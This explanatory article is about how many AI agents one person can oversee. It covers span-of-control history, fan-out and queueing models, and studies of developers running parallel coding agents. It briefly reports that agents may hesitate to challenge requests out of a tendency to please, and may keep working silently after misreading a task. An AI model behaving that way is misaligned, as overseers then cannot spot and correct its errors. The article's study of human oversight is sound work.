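# Span of control and single-channel bottlenecks in overseeing many AI agents

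## What does it mean to oversee many agents?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, without a person approving each step. According to McKinsey figures that The Irish Times reported in 2026, 40 per cent of companies with revenue of $1 billion or more use agents widely, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Starting another agent takes a command and some money, but it doesn't give the overseer more time or faster reading speed. An overseer with too many agents may leave some idle waiting for instructions, or miss mistakes made by those still working.

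An engineer at a company that sells concert tickets might start twelve coding agents to move the booking records from an old database to a new one. Each agent reads the existing program, writes changes, runs tests and reports to her. Nine of them do their part themselves. The other three have larger parts, so each starts four agents of its own, divides the work among them and assembles the results. Twenty-four agents are now at work, but the engineer has given instructions to only twelve of them.

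A worker is an agent that carries out assigned tasks and directs no other agent. Of the twenty-one workers here, nine report directly to the engineer and twelve report to three orchestrators, which are AI agents that divide a task, assign the parts to other agents and combine the results. An overseer is a person or AI system that directs other agents, checks their work and can stop or correct them. The engineer is an overseer, and so is each orchestrator if it checks its four workers' output rather than just combining it. Span of control is the number of agents or people that report directly to one overseer, so each orchestrator's span is four and the engineer's is twelve (nine workers and three orchestrators). Depth is the number of layers of overseers above a worker, including the top layer, so it is one for the nine workers and two for the other twelve. When neither a lower-level worker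 nor its orchestrator can settle a problem, the problem goes up to the engineer, which is called an escalation.

Such a structure can appear without anyone planning it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind for handing tasks to AI agents, describes delegation as potentially recursive, since an agent's whole task may be to find other agents and assign work to them. The engineer may not know how many agents are working for her at a given moment.

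### Directing and checking

The engineer does three kinds of directing, often in a single message. Goal-setting means deciding what to achieve, within which limits, and what counts as done. For example, every booking must survive the move, the site may be down for at most ten minutes, no agent may touch card numbers, and the job is finished when both databases have given the same answers for a week. Task command means telling particular agents which tasks to do and when, such as telling agent 4 to rewrite the refund code today and agent 7 to wait until agent 4 finishes. Coordination means keeping the agents' work from colliding with, duplicating or blocking other work. If agents 4 and 9 both need to change the file that calculates prices, someone has to decide which goes first.

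Checking is a separate job from directing, and means comparing what an agent did with what the goal required. Directing twelve agents may take only twelve short messages, but checking them requires reading or testing their work, or arranging for something else to do so. An engineer who gives instructions quickly can keep all twelve busy for an afternoon and have read only five agents' changes by evening. The engineer would appear to have got a lot done, but any errors in the other seven agents' changes would still be there.

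Writers on AI agents divide these jobs in different ways. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists two separate competencies for engineers. The first is orchestration, which covers coordinating workflows, resolving conflicts between agents and allocating computing resources. The second is human judgment and accountability, which combines goal-setting (how much risk is tolerable) with checking (who signs off on the architecture, the security and the release). *OrchVis* (2025), a design for a system through which people supervise several agents, gives most of the directing to an AI. An orchestrating agent supervises the others and summarizes their output, while the person stays at what the paper calls a strategic level. This relieves the person of task command and coordination, but it also changes the checking, because the person can't find an error in a summary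 that omits it.

### Four arrangements

Four basic arrangements recur in systems of many agents, and most real ones are variations or mixtures of them.

In the simplest arrangement, one overseer has only direct reports. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, offers a version of this with its "subagents". Osmani explains in *Claude Code Swarms* that these report to a single parent and cannot talk to each other. The arrangement is also a single channel if every report, question and instruction has to pass through the overseer and the overseer handles them one at a time.

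A tree puts more overseers between the top and the workers. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes the usual sequence. An orchestrator at the root formulates the goal from what the user wants and splits it into sub-tasks. Manager agents split those again and pass them to workers, and results travel back up through the managers to the root. According to the review, an advantage of this structure is that new agents can join at the lower levels without overwhelming the orchestrator. The review bases this claim on the shape of the tree and reports no measurements to support it. The claim holds only if the managers handle most of what the new agents send up without passing it on.

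Peers without a head have equal standing and no agent above them. The twelve coding agents could share a list of open tasks and each take the next one. The Contract Net Protocol, an older scheme that Tomašev and his co-authors describe, works by auction. An agent announces a task, others bid based on what they can do, and the announcer picks a bidder. The engineer would still set the group's goal and check the result, but task command would no longer pass through her.

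The fourth arrangement is a tree with links between peers. One example, also in Claude Code, is what Anthropic calls "agent teams". A lead session assigns tasks and combines the results, while the other sessions work independently and message each other directly. The user can address any session without going through the lead. Osmani adds that the team shares a task list that records dependencies, and that a session can claim a new task when it finishes one. So the lead is still formally at the top, but the other sessions handle some of the coordination and even choose some of their own tasks.

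### Where "span of control" comes from

People were asking how many subordinates one superior can handle long before AI. *Span of Control* (Rogers, 1972), a US Army War College paper, credits the British general Sir Ian Hamilton with first bringing the principle to public attention. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprints the relevant passage from Hamilton's 1921 book, which says that an ordinary person can effectively manage between three and six others. Hamilton thought that two heads of branches would leave a superior without enough to do, three would keep him fairly busy, and six would give most bosses a ten-hour day. He recommended groups nearer three at the top of an organisation and nearer six at the bottom, where each member carries less responsibility. As a warning, he described a politician who took over munitions for a time and gave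 seventeen subordinate chiefs direct access to himself. According to Hamilton, the man held up the work of others and nearly died of overwork as a result.

Hamilton was generalising from experience. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, tried to supply a theory in a 1933 paper, which quotes Hamilton and appears as a chapter in the 1937 volume. *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011) records that Lyndall Urwick, one of the volume's editors and later the best-known advocate of narrow spans, helped him formulate the theory. Graicunas thought that supervisors underrate their load because they count only their relationships with individual subordinates. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each of them singly, which makes two relationships. He also deals with Dick while Harry is present and with Harry while Dick is present, which adds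 two more because people behave differently in company. What Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick bring the total to six, since Tom must bear both in mind when the two have to work together in his absence.

With n subordinates the count runs as follows. There are n direct single relationships. Each subordinate stands in a relationship to each of the n − 1 others, and Graicunas counts both directions, which gives n(n − 1) cross relationships. For the groups, he counts every combination of two or more subordinates once for each member in it. Any one subordinate belongs to 2^(n−1) − 1 such combinations, since each of the others is either in or out, and the case in which all are out is no group. That gives n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships. Added together:

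total = n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

Graicunas also worked out a lower count, in which each pair and each group figures only once.

| Subordinates | Direct single | Cross | Group | Total | Total on the lower count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 41 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 | 78 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 | 283 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 | 4,161 |

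Adding a fifth subordinate more than doubles the number of relationships within the group, from 44 to 100. Graicunas concluded that a superior should have at most five subordinates and most probably only four.

The formula doesn't yield that number by itself, though. Graicunas assumed that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships. Those are exactly the figures for four subordinates, so his assumption already contained the limit. The formula also counts possible relationships rather than work. As Rogers observes, it doesn't account for how often a relationship matters or how serious it is when it does. Most of the 24,564 group relationships it counts for twelve subordinates will never take up anyone's time.

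Organisations have long exceeded the recommended spans. Rogers cites a 1951 survey by the American Management Association in which more than half of 100 large companies had nine or more executives reporting to the president, and ten of them had exactly twelve. Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, cite Joan Woodward's study of British industrial firms, where chief executives had a median of six subordinates but first-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50. Their own data on 678 Texas school districts show an average of 13.8 teachers per administrator and 2.4 school-level administrators per central-office administrator. These spans follow Hamilton's pattern of being narrower at the top and wider below, but the numbers differ from his. The figures don't show how many subordinates a superior can supervise *well*, since a president with twelve direct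 reports may be neglecting eight of them, but they do show that organisations can exceed a span of five without visibly breaking down.

Graicunas argued that wide spans were possible because cross and group relationships matter much less when subordinates' work does not come into contact. A general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. Urwick later included this condition in his rule, which limits a supervisor to five or at most six subordinates "whose work interlocks".

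The same condition applies to the twelve coding agents. If each moves a part of the database that no other agent touches, the engineer's load grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. *OrchVis* cites this rate as the minimum for a person who coordinates sub-groups directly, with effort growing at least in proportion to the number of sub-groups. If all twelve agents change the same program, 66 pairs might conflict, and they can do so even when the agents cannot communicate with each other. How the engineer divides the job therefore affects her span of control as much as her capacity does.

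Research on span of control declined after 1946, when Herbert Simon attacked the management principles of the day as ambiguous and contradictory. Meier and Bohte think the aftermath obscured the fact that hardly anyone had studied the matter empirically. Luther Gulick, Urwick's co-editor, had conceded in 1937 that science had no final answer to how many subordinates one manager can oversee. He suggested that the number would depend on how varied the subordinates' functions are, how stable the organisation is, and how far apart its people work.

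### From staff to AI agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* applies the concept of span of control to AI and splits it into two questions. The first is how many orchestrators a system needs for a given number of workers. Narrower spans require more orchestrators and usually more layers. The second, which Tomašev and colleagues consider essential to answer, is how many agents one expert can supervise reliably before becoming too fatigued or letting too many errors through. They give no number for either. They think the right span depends on the goal and the domain, on how capable and reliable the agents and their overseers are, and on how much an organisation will pay for accuracy. They add that critical tasks may justify close, expensive oversight, while coarser oversight may be enough for routine ones.

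This question is harder than the one Graicunas asked because it includes an error rate. The error rate also distinguishes the question from fan-out, an estimate of how many robots or agents one person can keep busy, since agents can be fully occupied and still be wrong.

Agents differ greatly from staff, but some of what managers know about staff applies to agents too. Kit Krugman, chief people officer at the software company Altana, told a columnist whose piece ran in The Irish Times that both staff and agents need feedback and direction.

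Agents differ from people in speed and cost, and they don't tire, though their human overseers do. They are also easier to add. A manager who wants another engineer has to hire and train one, but Anthropic's agent teams are made up of Claude Code instances, each with its own working memory, and a user can start another at will.

Agents that are copies of one another share the same faults. Tomašev and colleagues warn that failures become more correlated when the agents that receive tasks are too alike, so if one of the engineer's twelve agents misreads something, several others probably will too. Agents may also fail without any visible sign. The same newspaper column contrasts them with older software, which crashes or displays an error message when something goes wrong. They may be slow to object, too. Human subordinates sometimes keep quiet in front of a much more senior superior, and Tomašev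 and colleagues expect something similar from AI agents, whose tendency to please and follow instructions can make them reluctant to challenge a request. A slight misunderstanding of what the person at the top wanted can then pass down a long chain of delegation without any agent questioning it.

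## How many agents can one overseer attend to?

An engineer who starts twelve agents will eventually find several of them stopped, waiting for her answer. How many she can keep going depends on how long an agent works by itself and how long she takes to get it going again. Researchers turned this into a formula for robots in the early 2000s, when most robots in use still needed several people each and the hope was that one person could run several.

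### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with a single robot. A robot that nobody attends to gradually becomes less effective, for example because it drifts off course or runs into a tree. Neglect time is how long it works acceptably before it needs attention again, and interaction time is how long the operator (the person in charge of the robots) then needs to deal with it. From these two they compute the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

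attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Suppose one of the engineer's agents works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of her time, in which she reads its question, looks at what it has done and answers. The whole cycle takes 24 minutes, so the agent takes up 4/24, or one sixth, of her time. If every agent takes up a sixth, she has time for six. That number is her fan-out, and it is the inverse of attention demand:

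fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (20 + 4) / 4 = 6

In the ideal case the engineer goes round her six agents, spends 4 minutes with each, and gets back to the first just as its 20 minutes run out. At any moment five agents are working and she is helping the sixth.

Neglect time turned out to be hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first tried placing simulated robots at random spots, giving them random goals and timing how long they made progress. The times came out much longer than those in actual use. Videos showed operators steering robots away from dead ends before they got stuck, and setting them nearby goals because they didn't trust them with the difficult stretches. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much a robot kept moving while its operator was attending to it. So they switched to activity time, which runs from an operator's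 command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Overlap is the share of interaction time during which the robot is also active. A car moves nearly all the time its driver is steering, so its overlap is close to 1. Its neglect time is tiny, so its fan-out is about 1. A factory robot does nothing while someone sets it up, so its overlap is 0, but it may then run for months. With an overlap of 1, this formula gives the same result as the earlier one, which is 24/4 = 6 in the engineer's case. A coding agent that has stopped to ask a question has an overlap of 0, so the result is 20/4 = 5, the number of agents working in her ideal round.

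Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood think it has at least four parts: finding out which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. Finding the robot takes longer when there are more of them, and recalling what it was doing takes longer the more the robots' situations differ. A fan-out computed by watching an engineer oversee two agents is therefore likely to be too high for an engineer overseeing twelve.

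### When requests arrive at random

Agents need help at irregular times. One finds a file missing after 3 minutes and another runs for 50, so the engineer sometimes has nothing to do and sometimes has three agents waiting. Queueing theory has a standard model for this, with one server (the engineer) and a finite number of sources of requests (her agents). Suppose neglect time still averages 20 minutes and interaction time 4, but both follow an exponential distribution. Short times are then common and long ones rare, and how long an agent has already run doesn't help predict when it will stop. The engineer helps one agent at a time, and a stopped agent stays idle until she has finished with it.

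Take six agents, and let n be the number that have stopped, including the one she is helping. The other 6 − n are working, and each stops once every 20 minutes on average, so n goes up by one at a rate of (6 − n)/20 per minute. When at least one agent has stopped, she finishes with one every 4 minutes on average, so n goes down at a rate of 1/4 per minute. Over a long period, n must go up from any given value as often as it comes back down to it. If P(n) is the share of time in which n agents have stopped, then

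P(n) × (6 − n)/20 = P(n + 1) × 1/4

P(n + 1) = P(n) × (6 − n)/5

If n = 0 has a weight of 1, the formula gives the other weights in turn. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights, 5.212, converts it to a share of time.

| Agents stopped | Weight | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19.2% |
| 1 | 1 × 6/5 = 1.2 | 23.0% |
| 2 | 1.2 × 5/5 = 1.2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 1.2 × 4/5 = 0.96 | 18.4% |
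| 4 | 0.96 × 3/5 = 0.576 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.576 × 2/5 = 0.230 | 4.4% |
| 6 | 0.230 × 1/5 = 0.046 | 0.9% |

The engineer is idle for 19.2 per cent of the time, when all six agents are working, and busy for the other 80.8 per cent. She finishes a request every 4 minutes when busy, so overall she finishes 0.808/4 = 0.202 requests per minute. An agent works for 20 minutes on average after each request, so the average number of agents working is 0.202 × 20 = 4.04, compared with five in the ideal round.

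With twelve agents, 12 replaces 6 in the formula and the weights add up to about 290.6, so the engineer is free 1/290.6, or 0.3 per cent, of the time. She finishes 0.249 requests per minute and has 4.98 agents working, which is less than one more than she had with six agents. Of the seven that have stopped, she is helping one and six are waiting.

| Agents | Working | Being helped | Waiting in line | Average wait for help |
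|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 minutes |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 5.7 minutes |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 minutes |
| 12 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 24.2 minutes |
| 20 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 56.0 minutes |

On average, no more than five agents can be working at once. Even if the engineer never pauses, she finishes one request every 4 minutes, and each is followed by 20 minutes of work by an agent, so the limit is 20/4 = 5 however many agents she adds. Beyond about ten agents, nearly every extra one just makes the line of waiting agents longer.

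She may also start making mistakes before she gets near the ceiling. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In this model, four agents keep the engineer busy 60 per cent of the time, five agents 72 per cent and six agents 81 per cent. If the 70 per cent threshold applies to her kind of work, she should stop at four or five.

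### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling is neglect time divided by interaction time, so it rises if agents run longer without help or if helping them takes less time. If the average neglect time goes from 20 to 40 minutes, the ceiling goes from 5 to 10, and the number of agents working, out of twelve, rises from 5.0 to 8.8. Cutting the average interaction time from 4 minutes to 2 has the same effect on the number working, but agents then wait an average of 5.3 minutes for help, compared with 10.5 minutes if neglect time doubles.

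Improving one of the two times can also worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders as statements in formal logic. It might reason for itself and run for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the operator would be worse off.

Better scheduling can bring a small team closer to the ceiling but can't raise it, because the engineer still needs 4 minutes per request on average. If she could space out the requests of six agents perfectly, five would be working instead of four. With twelve agents, 4.98 are already working, so better scheduling would add almost nothing. Choosing the order in which to answer requests helps only if she has some idea how long each will take. Otherwise, the average number working is the same whichever agent she picks.

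### Tests with robot operators

Olsen and Wood tested their formula in simulated mazes, where people sent robots to find targets by dragging each robot's goal across a map. The first participants, paid only for taking part, often made little effort. So the researchers put eight people in a room with identical computers, had them race and gave prizes to the fastest three. Each race had 18 robots and 10 targets, and robots had to explore the maze before the operator could see it. Olsen and Wood deliberately supplied more robots than anyone could use, and took the average number moving as the measured fan-out.

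| Type of robot | Obstacles on 35% of the maze | Obstacles on 22% | 35%, on a smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a path around what it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

More capable robots and easier mazes both raised fan-out, as the formula predicts. The smaller display, which forced operators to scroll, lowered it. Olsen and Wood couldn't time interactions directly, since most of an interaction happens in the operator's head, so they divided activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort. All three robot types had the same controls, so their interaction effort should have been the same. It was roughly the same in the first test, at 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, but on the smaller display the simplest robots required noticeably more effort than the others. The formula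 fits fairly well, but the experiment is a consistency check rather than an independent test, because it calculated interaction effort from the formula it was testing.

Another of their tests shows that a higher fan-out can come with less work done. When they tripled the speed of the bouncing robots from 3 to 9, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.97, because faster robots hit obstacles sooner. But multiplying the average number of moving robots by their speed gives 13.3 at the slow speed and 17.7 at the fast one, so the faster robots covered more ground even though fewer of them were moving. By the same logic, an engineer could raise fan-out by using slower agents without getting any more work done.

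Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, measured results as well as activity. Twelve people each played six eight-minute sessions with two, four, six or eight simulated robots. They used the robots to fetch objects from a maze that would "blow up" at the end and destroy any robot still inside. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a sensor image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

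The number of objects people collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six and eight brought out only about three more objects than teams of two, although some of the extra objects lay deeper in the maze. Teams of six or eight also lost clearly more robots than teams of two or four. The best team size overall was between four and six, and Crandall and Cummings note that the exact number depends on how valuable a robot is compared with an object.

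The operators also changed their behaviour with the size of the team. With two robots, they had time to spare and kept correcting routes, which shortened neglect times. With eight, they left the robots alone for longer and were worse at picking the one that most needed help. Neglect time therefore depended heavily on the number of robots, even though the robots were the same, so it is risky to measure it with a small team and use it to predict the limit for a large one. The original formula did badly for this reason. Its predicted limit rose almost linearly with the number of robots in the session that supplied the data, and was between four and six only when that session had six or eight robots.

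### Waiting and unnoticed problems

Cummings and Mitchell wanted a formula that included delays. They distinguished between time in which a vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another one, and time in which it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They added both to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In their experiment, twelve people, most with military or piloting experience, each oversaw four simulated unmanned aircraft. The aircraft flew pre-planned missions against air defences, and the operators had to replan when something unexpected happened. Three people used each of four versions of the planning display, which ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

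Operators took 81.5 seconds on average to deal with an aircraft in trouble, and time in the queue averaged 35.0 seconds. Time lost to problems that the operator hadn't noticed averaged 263.7 seconds. Typically, the operator had forgotten to order an aircraft to fire and left it circling, or hadn't redirected one that was flying into a danger zone. In the busier sessions, including waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. Even the smallest drop, 36 per cent, was large for the most automated version, which should have needed little attention.

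A more helpful display could make things worse. One version highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. In the busier sessions, its users spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they missed what was happening to their aircraft, and long queues built up. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are weak evidence. The finding that a large share of time was lost to unnoticed problems is more convincing, because that share did not differ significantly between displays.

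The revised formula overcorrects for time in the queue, though. In the engineer's case with six agents, the average wait is 5.7 minutes, so the formula gives 20/(4 + 5.7) + 1 = 3.1, although four agents are working and she is usually helping another. The formula counts an agent's wait as if it used up her time, but she spends that time helping other agents. Crandall and Cummings tried the formula on their maze data, and its predictions were fairly consistent but too low. They also tried a method from Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, which accounts for how well each robot performs with and without attention. It predicted a best team size of three from the data for three of the four team sizes, and five from the data for the other. None of the methods they compared consistently predicted the observed four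 to six.

### What the operator believes

Olsen and Wood saw operators intervene before their robots needed it, and Crandall and Cummings saw the same with small teams. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) build this into the formula by splitting neglect time into how long the robot can operate by itself and how long the human thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound, which they call potential fan-out. The further the human's estimate is from the robot's ability, the further actual fan-out falls below that bound. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate.

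The engineer gets less work from her agents if she either underestimates or overestimates how long they can run unattended. Suppose they can run for 20 minutes but she trusts them for only 8. If she interrupts each one after 8 minutes and spends 4 minutes on it, she can handle (8 + 4)/4 = 3 agents instead of 6. If she instead thinks they can run for 40 minutes and waits that long to return, each agent works for 20 minutes out of every 44, and on average only 2.7 of her six agents are working.

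The same research group repeated the comparison with a new task in *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), and the new model was again more accurate than two older ones. Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), covers three experiments and concludes that the number of robots a person can handle depends on how well the person's attention matches what the robots can do, rather than on the robots' autonomy alone. It also extends the model to commands addressed to whole groups of robots. These results all come from one group testing its own model, so independent tests would be useful.

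An early visit can be worthwhile. Olsen and Wood's operators were sometimes right to turn a robot round before it entered a dead end. If the engineer checks an agent after 8 minutes and finds that it has misunderstood the task, she loses some fan-out but saves 12 minutes of useless work.

### Can the true maximum be higher than fan-out?

Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In her mathematical analysis and simulations, the largest team a human can manage is always at least equal to fan-out. The fan-out formula uses averages, and she argues that its supposed upper bound is really a lower bound once task lengths vary or the robots differ.

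An earlier paper, Mau and Dolan's *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, shows how such a result can arise. It simulates an operator who follows a list that puts short requests ahead of long ones, with an adjustment for when each request arrived. Suppose two robots request help at the same time, one needing 10 minutes and the other 5. If the operator takes the long request first, the robots are out of action for 10 and 15 minutes, or 25 in total. Taking the short one first reduces this to 5 and 15, or 20 in total.

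They then simulated 25 robots with a neglect time of 180 units and counted how many the operator could help within that time. In one test, requests took about 5, 25 or 45 units, an average of 25, so the fan-out formula gives 180/25 = 7.2 robots helped, not counting the extra one it adds. The operator helped 6.6 on average when taking requests in order of arrival, and 11.1 with the new ordering. When requests took 5, 85 or 165 units, these numbers fell to 1.8 and 6.5.

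Much of this gain comes from stopping the count at 180 units, when many of the long requests are still waiting. If the mission goes on and the operator doesn't give up on those robots, they need help too, and the average request again takes 25 units. The ordering therefore doesn't raise the ceiling in the queue model, though it can be very useful on a short mission or when most of the robots' problems are quick to fix.

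The researchers also mean different things by a maximum, so Mau's claim and the claim that fan-out overstates capacity can both be right. In the queue model with six agents, the engineer is free 19 per cent of the time, so a seventh agent is still worth having and raises the number working from 4.0 to 4.4. A twelfth adds only about 0.02. If the maximum is the largest team for which another agent still adds some work, it is well above the fan-out of 6. If it is the number of agents working, it stays below what fan-out suggests.

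Which measure matters depends on how harmful waiting is. A coding agent that has stopped to wait for an answer does little harm, so the engineer might reasonably run eight or nine. Waiting is more dangerous for an aircraft near enemy air defences, and in Crandall and Cummings's maze, operators with larger teams lost more robots. Mau and Dolan also assume that the operator always follows the list and that robots accurately estimate how long their own problems will take to fix. Perkins and colleagues studied what happens when people decide for themselves when to step in.

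### Where AI agents don't fit the model

*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* sets out two conditions for treating an operator and a group of robots as a queue: the robots' actions must be independent, and each robot must be able to detect that it needs help and tell the operator. AI agents often don't meet either condition.

Crandall and Cummings also assumed independent tasks, as does the queue calculation above. If the engineer's agent 7 can make progress only while agent 4 is supplying it with rewritten code, then agent 7 also loses time whenever agent 4 is waiting for her. In the queue model with six agents, each agent is working 67 per cent of the time, but both agents in any given pair are working only 48 per cent of the time. Copies of the same agent also share faults, so their requests may arrive in a bunch instead of at random.

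Olsen and Wood's robots stopped moving when they were in trouble, so problems were easy to see. Crandall and Cummings's display showed a warning next to any robot that had reached its goal or needed help with an object, and a robot without a warning was doing fine. But an AI agent that has misread its task may keep writing code at full speed, and it would count as working in the fan-out formula. If it went wrong after 5 minutes but stopped to ask a question only after 20, its real neglect time was 5 minutes, and the fan-out for useful work was (5 + 4)/4 = 2.25 instead of 6.

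To find such errors, the engineer has to check the work even when no agent has asked for anything. Suppose that each time an agent stops, she answers its question in 4 minutes and then spends another 6 reading what it has written. Interaction time rises to 10 minutes, so fan-out falls from 6 to (20 + 10)/10 = 3, and the ceiling on the number of working agents falls from 5 to 2. She still catches only the errors she can spot in 6 minutes of reading.

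She also doesn't know when an agent will need her. Robots on a planned route have a rough arrival time, but a coding agent given a vague bug report might finish in 2 minutes or work for an hour without making progress, and it may not detect that it is stuck. An average of 20 minutes is little help in deciding when to check a particular agent. If she waits for it to ask for help, she risks the long unnoticed delays that Cummings and Mitchell measured, but if she checks often, she can handle fewer agents.

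## How many AI agents do people manage to oversee in practice?

Developers who regularly run several coding agents at once mostly run two to four. That count comes from a small group of experienced users at one company, and it doesn't show whether they catch the agents' mistakes, which researchers have measured much less often. Nearly all the evidence on both questions comes from software development.

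### How many agents developers run

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organisation for *ParallelPilot* in June 2026, half of them PhD interns. All used AI coding assistants several times a day, and ten had run sessions (running agents, each with its own conversation) in parallel more than 30 times. They estimated that they did 45 per cent of their coding with several sessions at once, 49 per cent with a single session and 6 per cent without AI.

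Eight of the 14 reported running three sessions at a time, the most common setup, and most worked with two to four. The most each person had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, with five people reporting five and one reporting eight. One engineering manager also described sending small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

The developers mostly started extra sessions to fill the time they would have spent waiting for an agent, a build or a test. This works until the waiting time is used up. One developer who ran five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", as the fan-out arithmetic predicts for someone near the most sessions one person can handle.

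All 14 said that overseeing several agents strained their attention. One would return to the first window and no longer remember what the agent there was supposed to be doing. Another missed alerts from other sessions when absorbed in one. People most consistently missed agents' questions and errors, which needed the quickest response. Cummings and Mitchell's aircraft operators had the same trouble, losing far more time to problems they hadn't noticed than to queues.

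To manage their agents, 11 of the 14 developers divided tasks so that agents wouldn't edit each other's code. One developer who had let agents make overlapping changes to the same codebase found that reconciling the changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Seven kept written notes of what each session had decided, and ten arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance.

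### A tool that raised output but not control

Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, around these habits. The user gives it a list of tickets (short descriptions of tasks). An AI model identifies which tickets depend on each other or change the same files, and proposes which agent should do what and in which order. A logger records and summarizes each session, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, which have finished and which are waiting for an answer.

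Sixteen employees tested the tool in August 2026. All had tried running agents in parallel, but 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each person worked on two small apps with six tickets each, spending up to 20 minutes per app. They used the tool for one app and not the other, and the researchers varied the order.

| Average per participant, unless stated | Without the tool | With the tool |
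|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| "Tracking every agent took mental effort" (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
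| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Tickets per minute rose by 63 per cent, and the peak number of agents each person used rose by about one. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant, nor were the differences in how much participants trusted the agents' output. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in control. People became much better at noticing when an agent needed attention, but there is no clear sign that they became better at correcting it.

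The interviews afterwards suggest a reason. Without the tool, participants had to click through their sessions to check on them, and some said this refreshed their memory of what each agent was working on. The dashboard saved them this effort, but they knew less about the code when they had to step in. One participant felt inclined to keep moving forward and inspect less.

The trial doesn't show how many agents a person can handle. The tool's default plan used three agents, the usual number in the interviews, so the average peak of 3.25 partly reflects the default. The tickets also allowed at most four agents to work safely at once, because two of the six changed the same file and another two had to be done in sequence. Twenty minutes also gave participants little time to lose track of the work.

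The trial provides even less evidence about quality. Participants didn't have to review any code, and the researchers checked only that a ticket reported as complete matched an actual change in the program. The 63 per cent is therefore a gain in tickets implemented, and some of that code may have been faulty. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how accurately people verified the work. They also tested the tool as a whole, so we can't tell which part helped. One hint is that the participants whose ratings for planning and dividing the work improved most also gained most in tickets completed, whereas better ratings for monitoring correlated only with *feeling* more efficient. That would fit the interviews, in which separable work made parallel sessions worthwhile, but correlations among 16 people are weak evidence.

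### How developers check the work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) looks at how developers check agents rather than how many they run. It is based on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and agents have improved a lot since then.

The developers did much of their oversight before an agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They rarely watched an agent at work and instead relied on signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway was often unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. If that is common, a dashboard that reports trouble sooner would save some wasted work, but the developer would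 still have to rewrite the instructions and restart the agent.

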